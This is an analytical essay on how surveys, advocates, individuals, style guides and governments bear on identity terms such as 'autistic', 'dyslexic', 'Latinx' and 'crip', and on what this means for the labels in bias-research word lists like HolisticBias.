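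In *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* (2022), Keating, Hickman and colleagues asked 654 autistic adults in 30 countries to select every term they would be happy to use. Buijsman and colleagues asked 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands to choose one label, and also summarised two earlier surveys, by Kenny and colleagues in the UK (2016) and by Bury and colleagues in Australia (2020).

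| Survey | Country | Autistic adults | Question | Identity-first | Person-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboas and colleagues | US | 299 | preferred way to identify oneself | 87% | 13% |
| Kenny and colleagues | UK | 502 | term for oneself | "autistic", about 40% | "person with autism", 18% |
| Bury and colleagues | Australia | 198 | most preferred term | "autistic", 38% | "person on the autism spectrum", 25% |
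| Keating and colleagues | 30 countries | 654 | every term one is happy to use | "autistic person", 79.5% | "person with autism" or similar, 23.9% |
| Buijsman and colleagues | Netherlands | 1,026 | one preferred label | 22.7% | 68.3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because respondents who can choose several terms will endorse more of them. Even within a single survey, the figure can depend on the question. *Linking knowledge and attitudes* reports that 61% of the autistic adults in the British survey endorsed "autistic", compared with 40% in the table. Kenny and colleagues let respondents choose several terms in one question and only one in another, so the 61% probably includes everyone who found the term acceptable, and the 40% only those who preferred it to all others.

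Despite these differences, all four surveys of English speakers favour identity-first language. Keating and colleagues compared the six countries with at least 50 respondents (Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US) and found no significant differences between them in the terms people accepted for an autistic person. Probably the best-supported generalisation about disability wording is that most autistic adults who answer such surveys in English prefer identity-first language. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias in ChatGPT, uses "autistic people" on these grounds and attributes the preference to "many members of the autistic community", a claim the surveys support.

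The surveys support the HolisticBias reviewers' choice of "autistic" over "with autism", but they don't show that the term is uncontroversial. In Australia, "autistic" was the most preferred term for 38% of respondents and the least preferred for 28%. That is close to a textbook case of a polarizing word, but the labels do not record the division.

The Dutch result is harder to interpret. The question, "Which label do you prefer when it comes to people with autism?", already contains the person-first form, which may explain part of the result. Buijsman and colleagues also found their respondents through a national autism register whose website had used person-first language almost exclusively. The identity-first options included "autisten", a noun that Dutch speakers also use as an insult. The Dutch respondents were about 45 on average, compared with about 32 for those of Keating and colleagues,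 but age explains little, since only 29.5% of the Dutch group aged 30 or under preferred identity-first language.

The register may also have reduced sampling bias. Most members had joined it for other reasons, often years earlier, whereas the British and Australian researchers recruited partly through social media and online forums, which attract activists who tend to favour identity-first language. The English-language majorities could therefore be somewhat inflated, though the bias would have to be very large to reverse a result like 87% to 13%. Bosman and Thijs found divided views among the 215 people they surveyed from the Dutch autism community, according to Simply Psychology's *Study Finds Divided Views on Autism Language Preferences*. A general statement about preferred wording for autism should therefore specify the language as well as the condition.

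### Parents and professionals

Taboas and colleagues surveyed 728 people in all. According to DO-IT's *What are language preferences regarding autism?* (2025), they included 81 parents, 44 other relatives or friends, 207 professionals and 97 people with no connection to autism, as well as the autistic adults. Most parents preferred identity-first language, as the autistic adults did. Professionals, relatives and friends leaned towards person-first language, and people with no connection to autism were about evenly split.

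The British survey found a similar gap. Almost half the professionals supported "person with autism", but only 18% of autistic adults and 14% of parents did. Dutch parents favoured person-first language by 82.5% to 11.9%, a wider margin than among Dutch autistic adults. Parents are therefore not a reliable substitute for autistic adults, since they supported person-first wording less than autistic adults did in Britain and more in the Netherlands. If a researcher pooled the groups, the result would depend on how many people from each had answered.

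Professionals have often learned person-first language as a rule to follow. Friedman and Gordon, who work for American disability organisations, write that some still believe identity-first language is wrong. Andrews, Powell and Ayers (2022), in *The evolution of disability language*, report that journal editors often tell disability researchers to use person-first language, and that they have received such instructions themselves. A preference among professionals may therefore reflect compliance with a style guide more than a considered view, and it is weak evidence about what autistic people want, since the guides often came before the preference.

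The preferred wording can also depend on the relation between the speaker and the person described. In *Person-first and identity-first disability language*, Grech, Koller and Olley (2025) surveyed 875 people with a wide range of health conditions. When referring to themselves, 42.2% mostly used identity-first language, 34.1% person-first language and 23.7% both. When referring to others, 39.4% mostly used person-first language, 34.0% both and 26.6% identity-first language. Respondents also considered identity-first language more appropriate from disabled people, family and friends than from health professionals, teachers or the media. Someone may therefore say "I'm disabled" and, without contradicting themselves, want a doctor to write "person with a disability".

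### Deafness, blindness, mental illness and other conditions

Sharif and colleagues made the broadest comparison between conditions. They received 519 responses and analysed 491, of which 365 came from the US, 112 from the UK and 14 from Canada. Respondents chose between identity-first language, person-first language and no preference.

| Disability category | People | Identity-first | Person-first | No preference |
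|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 112 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Learning | 36 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Auditory | 50 | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Mental health | 122 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Chronic illness | 149 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| Neurological | 53 | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| Visual | 248 | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Mobility | 104 | 39% | 46% | 14% |

According to the published summary, 49% preferred identity-first language, 33% preferred person-first language and 18% had no preference. But these percentages count each person once for every disability category they reported, so someone who reported three categories has three times the weight of someone who reported one. Adding up the results by country, which count each person once, gives about 42%, 38% and 20%, so identity-first language leads by 4 percentage points instead of 16.

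The same counting method makes the figure for mental health hard to use. Each respondent gave one preference, and the researchers counted it under every condition that person had. An autistic woman with anxiety who chose identity-first language because of her autism would count towards the 57% for mental health, even if she would never call herself "an anxious person". At least two respondents commented that they wanted identity-first language for autism but person-first for post-traumatic stress disorder or anxiety. This evidence doesn't safely support any general statement about how people with mental illnesses prefer others to describe them. The advice against "the mentally ill" has better support, but that support comes from an experiment on other people's attitudes.

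For deafness, 58% of respondents preferred identity-first language and 22% person-first language. Only 50 people responded, so the margin of error on the first figure is about 14 percentage points. A preference for "deaf person" is plausible, since the result fits the position of the National Association of the Deaf. But the category presumably also includes hard-of-hearing people who may not consider themselves part of a Deaf community. The survey doesn't show whether "a person who is deaf", which HolisticBias marks as dispreferred, bothers many people.

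Blind people who care about word order more often prefer "blind person", but a large share have no preference. They are often cited as firm supporters of identity-first language, and the National Federation of the Blind, a US advocacy organisation, rejected person-first language in a 1993 resolution. Sharif and colleagues advertised their survey through organisations like this one, yet only 40% of respondents with visual disabilities preferred identity-first language, and 29% had no preference. They also describe an older study by Bickford and colleagues, who interviewed 100 blind and low-vision people. In that study, 37% had no preference, and 76% of the rest favoured identity-first language, which is about 48% of everyone interviewed.

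People with mobility disabilities, neurological conditions and chronic illnesses leaned slightly towards person-first language, but the differences are too small to justify a general label for either wording. The British respondents as a whole also preferred person-first language, by 54% to 40%, although the UK government recommends "disabled people". About 80% of these respondents reported a chronic illness, which may explain their preference better than their nationality does.

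In 2022, Pearson and colleagues asked 902 neurodivergent adults in the UK to rate terms for their own conditions on seven-point scales. On average, respondents liked identity-first terms significantly more than person-first ones for seven of nine conditions, including autism, dyslexia, dyspraxia (a difficulty with coordination) and ADHD. People with Tourette's syndrome preferred person-first terms, and people who stutter leaned the same way, but not clearly. These two groups had only 27 and 17 members in the analysis.

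In the British survey, "dyslexic" was the favourite term for dyslexia, with an average rating of 5.70 out of 7, although HolisticBias and the list by Hutchinson and colleagues both favour "with dyslexia". Both lists are American, so all three sources could be right about the people consulted. But a researcher who applied the HolisticBias label to British users would treat a popular term as a rejected one.

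For ADHD, the average is misleading. The best-liked term was person-first, "person with ADHD", which scored 4.38. Identity-first terms scored higher overall only because the person-first group also included "person with attention differences", which scored 2.96 and which one respondent compared to calling short people "vertically challenged". Respondents were rejecting the euphemism rather than the word order, so there is no good basis for a general preference in either direction for ADHD.

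### People whom a majority figure leaves out

Even when a large majority prefers one wording, many people may prefer the other. In the survey by Taboas and colleagues, 13% of the 299 respondents, about 39 people, disagreed with the majority. The ratings that Pearson and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how many of their respondents did. Autistic respondents rated identity-first terms 1.63 points higher than person-first terms on average, with a standard deviation of 1.59. If the individual differences follow a bell curve, about 15% of them preferred the person-first terms. The same calculation for ADHD, with a difference of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 2.40, gives about 40%. Both average differences are statistically significant, although by these estimates the ADHD group is nearly evenly split.

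Members of the minority who prefer person-first wording may feel strongly about it. One autistic father told Pearson and colleagues that he hated identity-first language and "being told I must be a self-hater" for preferring the alternative. In *Understanding language preference* (2022), autistic people with a stronger autism identity liked identity-first terms more, while those who had experienced and internalised more stigma liked them less. But this correlation across a group doesn't justify calling an individual a self-hater. Someone who has often heard "autistic" used as an insult could dislike the word for that reason alone. According to *Social media shaping autism perception and identity*, the identity-first norm in online communities can alienate people who prefer other wording or feel that others are policing theirs.

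A choice between person-first and identity-first wording also leaves out people who dislike the name of the condition itself. For ADHD, Tourette's syndrome and several other conditions, the highest-rated option was "other", often without a suggested replacement. Many of Pearson's respondents objected to "disorder" wherever it appeared in the phrase. Others, more often those with dyslexia, dyspraxia or dyscalculia (a difficulty with numbers), did not regard their condition as a disability. A survey of 723 disabled students, cited by Sharif and colleagues, similarly found that students were uncomfortable being called "disabled", so neither "disabled person" nor "person with a disability" would suit them.

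Pearson and colleagues advertised through neurodiversity organisations and social networks. Dyslexic people who never think about disability politics were unlikely to see the advertisement, and even less likely to rate six terms for dyslexia. Of the respondents, 93% identified as disabled, 93% were white and 69% were women.

People with intellectual disabilities are almost entirely missing from these surveys. Pearson's survey included only eight people with learning disabilities, the usual British term for intellectual disabilities, which was too few for a statistical test. In the Dutch survey, about 71% of autistic adults reported an IQ above 115, compared with roughly one in six people in the general population. Only about six of the 1,026 adults reported an IQ of 70 or below, but about 15% of the children whose parents answered were in that range. The adult respondents therefore do not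 represent the adults many of these children will become. Parents' preferences did not vary significantly with their child's IQ, but this does not show what the children themselves prefer.

Some people who do not speak also face obstacles to taking part. Pearson and colleagues reached 17 people who were non-speaking or used aids such as communication boards. Their favourite term was "AAC user" (AAC stands for augmentative and alternative communication), and they rated "mute" the most offensive. The choice of noun evidently mattered more to them than word order, though a sample of 17 is too small to establish a general preference.

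The strongest argument for person-first language for intellectual disability is historical, since people with intellectual disabilities helped start the movement for it. None of these surveys shows whether most of them still want it. The "cognitive" category used by Sharif and colleagues is too broad to isolate intellectual disability, and its 71% may come largely from autistic respondents. Extending the autism result to people with intellectual disabilities would assign them a preference that hardly anyone has asked them about.

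## Who can speak for a group

Surveys record what the respondents prefer. A label on a word list goes further, because it tells people who never took part in a survey how to regard a word. Four things would have to be true for such a label to be authoritative:

1. There is an identifiable group whose view of the word counts.
2. The group has a settled view.
3. The people who assign the label know that view.
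4. Other people have a reason to follow it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A group might agree completely about a word but the labellers might misread the group's view, or the labellers might correctly report a view that outsiders have good reason to ignore. "Latinx", which HolisticBias marks as polarizing, is a good test case because pollsters have asked about it in large national surveys and politicians have tried to ban it.

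### Which group, and what it thinks of "Latinx"

The obvious people to ask about "Latinx" are those it describes, people in the United States with roots in Latin America or Spain. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has surveyed adults in this group about the word twice, in English and Spanish. It published the results in *About One-in-Four U.S. Hispanics Have Heard of Latinx* (Noe-Bustamante, Mora and Lopez, 2020) and *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noe-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024). Pew used panels that recruit mainly by random sampling of home addresses, so the results are less exposed to activist recruitment than those of most of the disability surveys. They are still imperfect, because only about 1% of the people originally approached ended up answering in 2023.

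| | December 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Latino adults surveyed | 3,030 | 5,078 |
| Have heard of "Latinx" | 23% | 47% |
| Use it or have used it for themselves | 3% | 4% |
| Of those who have heard of it: it should not describe the Latino population | 65% | 75% |
| Of those who have heard of it: it should | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all Latino adults who know it and object (calculated) | 15% | 35% |
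| Share of all Latino adults who know it and approve (calculated) | 8% | 11% |

The often-quoted figure that 75% object to "Latinx" covers only people who already knew the word. Out of all Latino adults, about 35% knew it and objected, 11% knew it and approved, and most of the rest had never heard of it. So it is not quite right to say that most Latinos reject the word. But as it spread between the two surveys, the share who knew it and objected grew by 20 percentage points, while the share who knew it and approved grew by 3.

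Many of the objections also seem mild. When Pew asked in 2023 whether it was good or bad for people to use "Latinx" more often, 36% of those who knew the word said bad, 12% said good and 38% said neither. So at least half of the people who objected to the word as a name for the whole population did not call its wider use bad. In a 2021 Bendixen & Amandi poll reported by Caplin News, 40% said the term offended them and 57% said it did not.

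These figures depend on whose views are counted. Supporters of "Latinx" value it mainly because "Latino" and "Latina" leave out people who are neither men nor women. One could argue that those people have the most at stake and that their views should count for more than those of people the older words already fit. Among lesbian, gay and bisexual Latinos who knew the word in 2023, 40% said it should be used to describe the population and 60% said it should not. About as many said wider use was good (26%) as said it was bad (25%).

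*Preferred Panethnic Terms Among Latina/o and Hispanic Sexual and Gender Minority People* (Ceja, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports which single term 517 people said described them best. "Latina" or "Latino" was the most common choice (29.8%), followed by "Hispanic" (24.4%), "Latinx" (16.6%) and "Latine" (9.1%), so no term came near a majority. The published counts show that 73 of the 127 nonbinary participants (57%) chose "Latinx" or "Latine", compared with only 31 of the 268 participants (12%) who were cisgender, meaning that their gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. The participants were volunteers who could answer in English, and at least 59% had a four-year degree, so the exact percentages may not hold for other LGBTQ Latinos. But the gap between nonbinary and cisgender participants is large enough that it would probably also appear in a better sample.

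"Latinx" is unpopular among Latinos as a whole and divides lesbian, gay and bisexual Latinos, but most nonbinary people in the one study that counted them chose either "Latinx" or "Latine". How the term is labelled therefore depends largely on which group's preferences count. More polling cannot settle which group that should be, because the answer depends on whether a name for everyone should follow the wishes of most people or of those whom the alternatives exclude.

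The group itself is also partly a product of official and academic classification. Pew's polls have long shown that people prefer a label from their country of origin, such as "Mexican" or "Cuban", to any term that covers all Latinos (Noe-Bustamante et al., 2020). In Ceja and colleagues' study, 11.4% either chose "Chicano" or "Chicana", names that many Mexican Americans use, or wrote in a term of their own, such as "Mexican". When people are asked which broad term they like best, one can be the clear favourite even if many of them would not have chosen a broad term themselves.

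### Who is polarized

HolisticBias does not specify whose disagreement makes a word polarizing. Among Latinos who know "Latinx" and have an opinion on it, about three oppose it for every one who favors it. "Polarizing" is literally true here, but a reader would probably imagine a more even split. "Dispreferred" would describe the majority view better but hide the nearly one quarter who favor the word. The division is also partly political. In 2023, 58% of Latino Republicans who knew the word thought its wider use was bad, compared with 25% of Latino Democrats.

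Most other Americans have no opinion of "Latinx" until someone gives them a reason to form one. In August 2022, Reich and Long (2024), in *Could Opposition to Gender-Neutral Language Become a Wedge Issue?*, asked 1,333 people of all ethnicities about the word. Half of them, chosen at random, first read a sentence explaining that it describes people of Latin American or Spanish ancestry without specifying gender. Without the explanation, 61.3% were undecided, 19.4% supported the word and 19.4% opposed it. With the explanation, opposition rose to 33%, while support rose only to 23.8%.

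Reich and Long estimated that being a Republican raised the probability of opposing "Latinx" from 23% to 32% and lowered the probability of supporting it from 25% to 15%. Respondents with warmer feelings towards transgender people were more likely to support the term, while those who worried about political correctness were more likely to oppose it. The panel was not a random sample of Americans, so the overall percentages are less reliable than the difference between the two halves.

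"Polarizing" therefore describes both populations. Latinos who know the word lean heavily against it, while outsiders are mostly indifferent and split by party once they learn its purpose. A label meant to reflect what the people concerned think should be based on the views of Latinos. A reviewer who follows the news could easily report the views of outsiders instead, since newspapers cover the public quarrel.

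The label "polarizing" is harder to defend for "Latine". In late 2023, more than a year after HolisticBias appeared, 79% of Latino adults had never heard of the word, so it could not have been dividing most of them. The reviewers may have been describing a real but much smaller debate among academics and activists. Smith and colleagues also mark "Latinx" as polarizing, yet they use it to name one of the communities they consulted and as the heading for a group of terms in their table. Any available name for the community would have displeased someone.

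### Individuals

People have the best claim to authority when they speak about themselves. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for gender. In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009), Talia Mae Bettcher argues that trans people have authority over their own gender. Woollard explains in *First-Person Authority over Gender* (2026) that this authority is ethical. Others should accept what someone says about their gender because doing so is part of respecting that person as an autonomous agent, not because the person is necessarily the best-informed observer.

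Some critics think this is too weak. Woollard discusses a case from the philosopher Gus Turyn, in which Dana meets Chris, who is nonbinary. Dana says "they" all evening to avoid giving offence but privately believes that Chris is a man. Chris would have reason to be hurt on finding out, although Dana's behaviour was faultless. Turyn concludes that others should also treat Chris's statement as the best available evidence of Chris's gender. Woollard argues that Bettcher's account can support this stronger authority, but that the authority is not absolute. A claim can fail, for example, when someone makes it to mock trans people. But outsiders almost never have the personal information needed to know that a claim has failed, and trying to get it would usually invade the person's privacy.

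*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* argues that even the ethical version of first-person authority is too demanding, because it creates an unqualified duty not to reject what people say about their identity. The essay proposes the weaker principle that people have a right to recognition when they can defend their self-identification against the objections raised.

These arguments are about which gender someone is, and a choice between two words for the same trait is usually a smaller matter. But the argument from respect also applies to word choice. If a woman asks a colleague to call her "autistic" rather than "a person with autism", he has a good reason to do it, whatever the surveys show. This case easily meets all four conditions: the group has one member, she knows her own mind, he can find out her preference by asking, and respect gives him a reason to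 comply.

People have this authority only over what they themselves are called. "I am Latinx" is a statement about the speaker, whereas "Latinx is the right word for Latinos" is also about millions of other people, who have the same authority over themselves. Even people who use the word appear to see the difference. In Pew's 2023 survey, only 24% of those who had called themselves Latinx preferred "Latinx" or "Latine" as the name for the whole population, while 61% preferred "Hispanic" or "Latino".

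Bias research also uses template sentences, such as "I'm an autistic dad", that don't describe a real person whom the researcher could ask. People's authority over how they themselves are described therefore can't supply the labels on a word list, though it does limit how those labels can be used. Marking "dyslexic" as "dispreferred", for example, gives nobody grounds to correct a man who calls himself dyslexic.

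Researchers who can ask people how they identify may not need an agreed term. Carlos Rodriguez-Diaz, a public health researcher at Boston University, takes this view in a commentary on the study by Ceja and colleagues. According to Boston University's *Hispanic, Latino/a, Latinx, and Latine* (2026), he advises health researchers to ask several questions about identity, explain unfamiliar labels and interpret the answers in light of people's histories.

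### Majorities and their reasons

A survey of a random sample is by far the best way to learn whether a group has a settled view. Unlike other sources of authority, it includes people whom no company would consult and who would never write a style guide. It also shows how many members disagree.

Whether others should adopt a majority's view of a term depends partly on why the majority holds it. The political scientists Marcel Roman and Amanda Sahar d'Urso analysed several surveys and found that Latinos were less likely to support a politician who said "Latinx". According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Study finds use of gender neutral Latinx by Democratic pols*, they traced this backlash to Latinos with negative attitudes towards LGBTQ people, and did not find that concern for the Spanish language was driving it. If people reject a word because they dislike those it was meant to include, their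 rejection is a poor reason for others to drop it. A bias researcher who labelled the word "dispreferred" on that basis would be passing on their prejudice.

Hostility to LGBTQ people can't be the whole explanation of the word's unpopularity. Roman and d'Urso were explaining lost votes, which is a narrower matter than dislike of a word. Such hostility is also unlikely to explain why 60% of the lesbian, gay and bisexual Latinos who knew "Latinx" said it should not describe the population. Critics also object that English speakers imposed the word, that it breaks the rules of Spanish and that it is hard to pronounce. Ruben Gallego, then a Democratic congressman from Arizona, banned it in his office and said people used it "to appease white rich progressives".

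Supporters and critics of "Latinx" could agree on all the survey results and still disagree about whether to use the word. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have described such disputes as negotiations over how people should use a word, in which the speakers argue about values without stating them openly. This description fits the "Latinx" dispute well. Supporters care more about including nonbinary people, while critics care more about keeping the language's conventions and a name that most of the group already accepts. Both concerns are reasonable, and the number of people who hold each view does not determine which matters more.

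Researchers can label a term "polarizing" to report that people disagree about it, without taking a side. They can also use "dispreferred" only to report a preference, if they state whose it is. But readers tend to take "dispreferred" as advice against using the term, and that advice depends on a value judgement that the reviewers may never have discussed.

A majority's preference can still give outsiders a reason to use a term, however good or bad the majority's arguments are. Someone writing about a whole population has to call it something, and choosing the word that bothers the fewest people is a sensible courtesy. By that standard a journalist should write "Hispanic" or "Latino", since 81% of Latino adults preferred one of the two in 2023. The same courtesy would favour "Latinx" for an individual who asks for it.

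### Advocacy organisations, experts and style guides

Unlike surveys, advocacy organisations can consider the arguments and commit to a position. Members can often replace leaders who misrepresent them. The organisations also have the staff and patience to change official practice. The US government began using "Hispanic" in the 1970s after Mexican American and other groups lobbied for data about their communities, which had been hard to get.

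An organisation's members are only part of the group it speaks for. The National Federation of the Blind rejected person-first language, for example, although fewer than half of blind and low-vision survey respondents preferred identity-first language. Organisations can also change their positions. One Latino civil rights organisation stopped using "Latinx" in 2021, according to Noe-Bustamante and colleagues' 2024 report, while other advocates kept it. A researcher who deferred to the community's organisations would have to choose between them.

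AI researchers usually consult invited experts, including the reviewers for HolisticBias. These experts can explain why a word bothers people and notice distinctions that a questionnaire would miss. Microsoft researchers gave such contributors unusual power in building *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how models treat disabled people. Over 100 disabled people attended five one-hour online workshops, and disabled contributors then helped define twelve categories of harm. The team left out any proposed harm that the people affected did not recognise as meaningful.

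This veto gave contributors real authority, but only to remove harms. They could not insist on including a harm that the test's designers were unable to detect, because each category also had to be observable in what models produced. The team recruited the workshop participants through a disability employee network, which would tend to favour people with jobs. The four people who judged the models' answers had experience of mobility disabilities, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision. The paper doesn't list deafness among these, although hearing and speech make up one of the five disability areas the test covers.

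The judges also disagreed with each other. Two of them rated each answer as harmful or safe, and they differed on 143 of 525 answers (27%). A fifth person then decided these cases, and the qualification Kim and colleagues give for that person is expertise in red teaming, which means deliberately provoking a model into failures. The team needed one rating per case, but the final ratings can be read as the verdict of disabled people only where the two judges agreed.

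The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò has criticised the habit of deferring to whichever members of a marginalised group happen to be in the room. Getting into the room usually takes education, contacts or a good job, so the people there often have less in common with the rest of the group than their hosts assume. Deference also lets the hosts avoid responsibility by saying they only did what the group asked. The criticism applies to word lists because a reviewer who knows someone at a technology company is more likely than most to have been to university, and education affects which terms people know. Among Latinos, 74% of college graduates know "Latinx", compared with 31% of those who did not go beyond high school.

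The criticism means that inviting one person doesn't make that person's opinion the group's. It is not a reason to stop inviting people, because without its reviewers, HolisticBias would have relied on the researchers' own guesses, which would have been worse.

Researchers who study participation in AI have raised a related concern about power. In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that companies can use consultation to make a project look legitimate, while the people consulted do unpaid or poorly paid work and have no say in whether the project goes ahead. In 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues saw more promise in participation but also warned that companies could co-opt it. Their more hopeful examples include Māori speakers who collected recordings of their language and kept control of the data.

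On this view, the important question is what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the company. Smith and colleagues thank 26 people by name for their feedback on the work and the word list. They also argue that publishing a list makes researchers accountable for how they classify people, and invite anyone to propose changes on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. But few people outside software know how to propose a change there, and the dataset's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

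Style guides have a different kind of authority. A newspaper or a university needs its writers to be consistent, and a guide gives them one answer to look up, often with an explanation. Writers have a reason to follow it even if another answer would have been equally good, just as drivers have a reason to keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses. But this reason applies only to people who write for that publisher, and the guide's answer doesn't show what the group thinks, particularly when its editors copied it from another guide.

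Dictionaries and language academies have the same limits. The *Oxford English Dictionary* includes "Latinx", but the Real Academia Española, which many people regard as the arbiter of correct Spanish, does not, and it has rejected "x" as a gender-neutral ending. These positions are compatible because the dictionary records what English speakers write, while the academy rules on Spanish. HolisticBias covers US English, so the academy's ruling is not directly relevant, although it may influence how bilingual readers feel about the word.

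### Governments

A government has to choose identity terms because it counts people and writes laws about them. It has an elected mandate and public procedures, and its choices are binding, unlike those of a survey or style guide. Its choices also shape the language. Congress passed a law in 1976 that required data on Americans with roots in Spanish-speaking countries, and "Hispanic" first appeared in a full census in 1980. The government added "Latino" in 1997, after people objected that "Hispanic" tied them to Spain. Noe-Bustamante and colleagues (2024) report that "Hispanic" was less familiar before its official adoption and spread afterwards, even though many people felt ambivalent about it. By 2023, 52% of Latino adults preferred it. A survey can therefore find a settled preference that a government helped to create.

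Smith and colleagues used the 2020 census as the model for the groups on HolisticBias's race and ethnicity axis, and their table puts "Middle Eastern" and "Arabic" under "white". When reviewers marked "Arabic", they were judging one word within a classification that the government had already drawn up.

An official term or category can also alienate the people it describes, even after decades of use. The University of Illinois' *Study* (2026) reports research led by the psychologist Brenda Straka on forms that ask about Hispanic or Latino origin separately from race. This common format consistently made Latino respondents feel excluded, and a proposed citizenship question added to their concern about stereotypes.

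Some politicians have tried to settle the status of "Latinx". In January 2023, on her first day as governor of Arkansas, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, banned it from state offices and called it "ethnically insensitive and pejorative". That same month, Democratic legislators in Connecticut introduced a bill to ban it from official communications. The bill's sponsor, Geraldo Reyes, who is of Puerto Rican descent, argued that Spanish already had a word, "Latino". Both measures match the opinion of most Latinos who know the term. But the Arkansas order would bind state employees whatever Latinos thought of the word, so it gives researchers no reason to think the word is pejorative.

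The federal government went further in 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on 20 January directing agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender" in applicable policies and documents, and to remove statements promoting what the order called gender ideology. Its stated aims were to protect women's single-sex spaces and base policy on biological fact. The following month, the National Park Service removed the word "transgender" from web pages about the Stonewall National Monument, which commemorates a 1969 uprising against a police raid on a gay bar in New York. Protesters objected that trans people had taken part in the uprising and that the change removed them from its history.

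These decisions show the main weakness of governments as authorities on identity terms. A government answers to the whole electorate, in which the group may be a tiny minority, and it can reverse its vocabulary after an election even if nobody in the group has changed their mind. For example, an agency's deletion of "transgender" did not make the term dispreferred among trans people.

A second order, in July 2025, required the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. The stated reasons were that people need accurate answers from AI and that developers had sometimes distorted facts about race or sex to serve a social agenda. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts for language models and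 gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

One objection is that a government that singles out one set of ideas as dogma has already taken a side. The rules do not list which identity terms are acceptable, so they don't settle the status of "Latinx" or "disabled person". They could still affect how developers treat such words, because a company that wants federal contracts has a commercial reason to avoid vocabulary that officials associate with diversity programmes. If its models then stopped using a term, that would be evidence of what the government wanted rather than what the people described by the term prefer.

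## How speaker and sentence change a term's standing

People may hear a term differently depending on who says it, even if a government or a majority prefers that term. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that a term may be offensive when an outsider uses it but preferred when an insider does, yet they give each term on their list at most one label.

### What a list loses when it stores only the word

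Whether a term is acceptable depends at least on the term, the speaker, the listener and the use. A simple list might distinguish only insiders from outsiders, among both speakers and listeners, and only four uses: describing oneself, describing someone else, insulting and quoting. It would still need 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 entries for each term, or 14 without the two in which an outsider uses the term to describe himself, whereas HolisticBias has one entry per term.

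The dataset's templates cover several of these situations. "Hi, I'm a queer dad" comes from an insider, if the speaker is telling the truth. "I have friends who are queer dads" could come from anyone, and "I think queer dads are the worst" is hostile whoever says it. The dataset gives "queer" no label, but any label would have applied to all three sentences. Smith and colleagues also ran the sentences through a program that detects offensive language, and its ratings depended heavily on both the descriptor and the template. It tended to flag ordinary self-descriptions beginning "I'm" as offensive if they contained "gay" or "with a limb difference".

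The listener matters because friends can tease each other with words that would hurt a stranger. Bolinger's *The Pragmatics of Slurs* distinguishes between offence that a hearer actually takes, offence that is reasonable given the hearer's evidence, and offence that is morally justified. If a speaker doesn't know that a word is a slur, his listeners may reasonably take offence even though he has done nothing to deserve it. A label such as "dispreferred" doesn't specify which kind of offence the reviewers had in mind.

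Mild words can depend on the speaker as well, as Grech, Koller and Olley found for identity-first language.

### "Crip" in four uses

"Crip" is short for "cripple", which became an insult for people with physical disabilities. Since the disability rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s, some disabled people have reclaimed it as a name for themselves. "Crip" is not on the HolisticBias list, but it illustrates how a term's standing can depend on who uses it, which a single label would not show.

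A disabled woman who calls herself a crip is usually expressing pride, or solidarity with people who have other disabilities. Some disabled people object that the word is still used as a slur, and others object that privileged people, often white academics, are leading the reclamation. It is also unclear who counts as an insider. Activists now use "crip" for people with any disability, but the insult mainly targeted people with mobility impairments, so a wheelchair user might not welcome it from someone with dyslexia.

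A non-disabled journalist who writes "crip activists" may be using the activists' own word out of respect. But readers can't see that intention, and disabled people who have reclaimed the word tend to regard it as theirs. "Disabled activists" would identify the same people with less risk.

"Crip" used as an insult is hostile even when it comes from another disabled person, and "dispreferred" would be far too mild a label for it. In a sentence such as "He called me a crip", the speaker is reporting someone else's hostility. A non-disabled critic who reviews the documentary *Crip Camp* has to use the word because it is in the title. A filter that blocked "crip" would remove the victim's complaint and the film review along with the insult.

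### Why slurs offend

Philosophers disagree about where the offence in a slur comes from, and their theories have different consequences for labelling a word outside any sentence.

Christopher Hom's 2008 theory locates a slur's offence in the word's meaning. On his account, a slur means roughly that members of a group deserve bad treatment because of traits that a stereotype attributes to them. This meaning comes from hostile institutions and practices, not from the speaker's intentions. The theory explains why a slur can be offensive from someone who means no harm, and why slurs for different groups vary in force. It also gives word lists the most support, because a reviewer could label a word much as a dictionary editor defines it.

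One difficulty for Hom's view is that slurs still offend in sentences that would cancel an ordinary meaning. Bolinger's example is "Henrik is not a kraut", which insults Germans even though it denies that Henrik is one. Reclaimed words are another difficulty, because a meaning that condemns a group can't also express pride in it. A defender of Hom could reply that these words have acquired a second meaning. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory of this kind by the philosopher Robin Jeshion, who distinguishes reclamation that expresses pride from reclamation that expresses camaraderie among insiders.

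If a word has two meanings, the label must apply to one of them, not to the spelling. Chance and colleagues found an extreme case in a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used a British slang word for a cigarette that is also a slur for gay men. Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for abuse, rated the post far more hateful than their LGBTQ+ annotators did.

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, not because of what they mean. People take offence when a speaker breaks the prohibition because this shows disregard for what the targeted group wants. The theory explains why "Henrik is not a kraut" still offends, since the speaker utters the prohibited word. It also predicts that quoting a slur can offend. Stojnić and Lepore (2025) likewise point out that merely uttering a slur is often taboo, and that media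 organisations and even legislators restrict some of these words. However, the theory still needs to explain why people prohibited these words in the first place, and the obvious answer is that they were already offensive.

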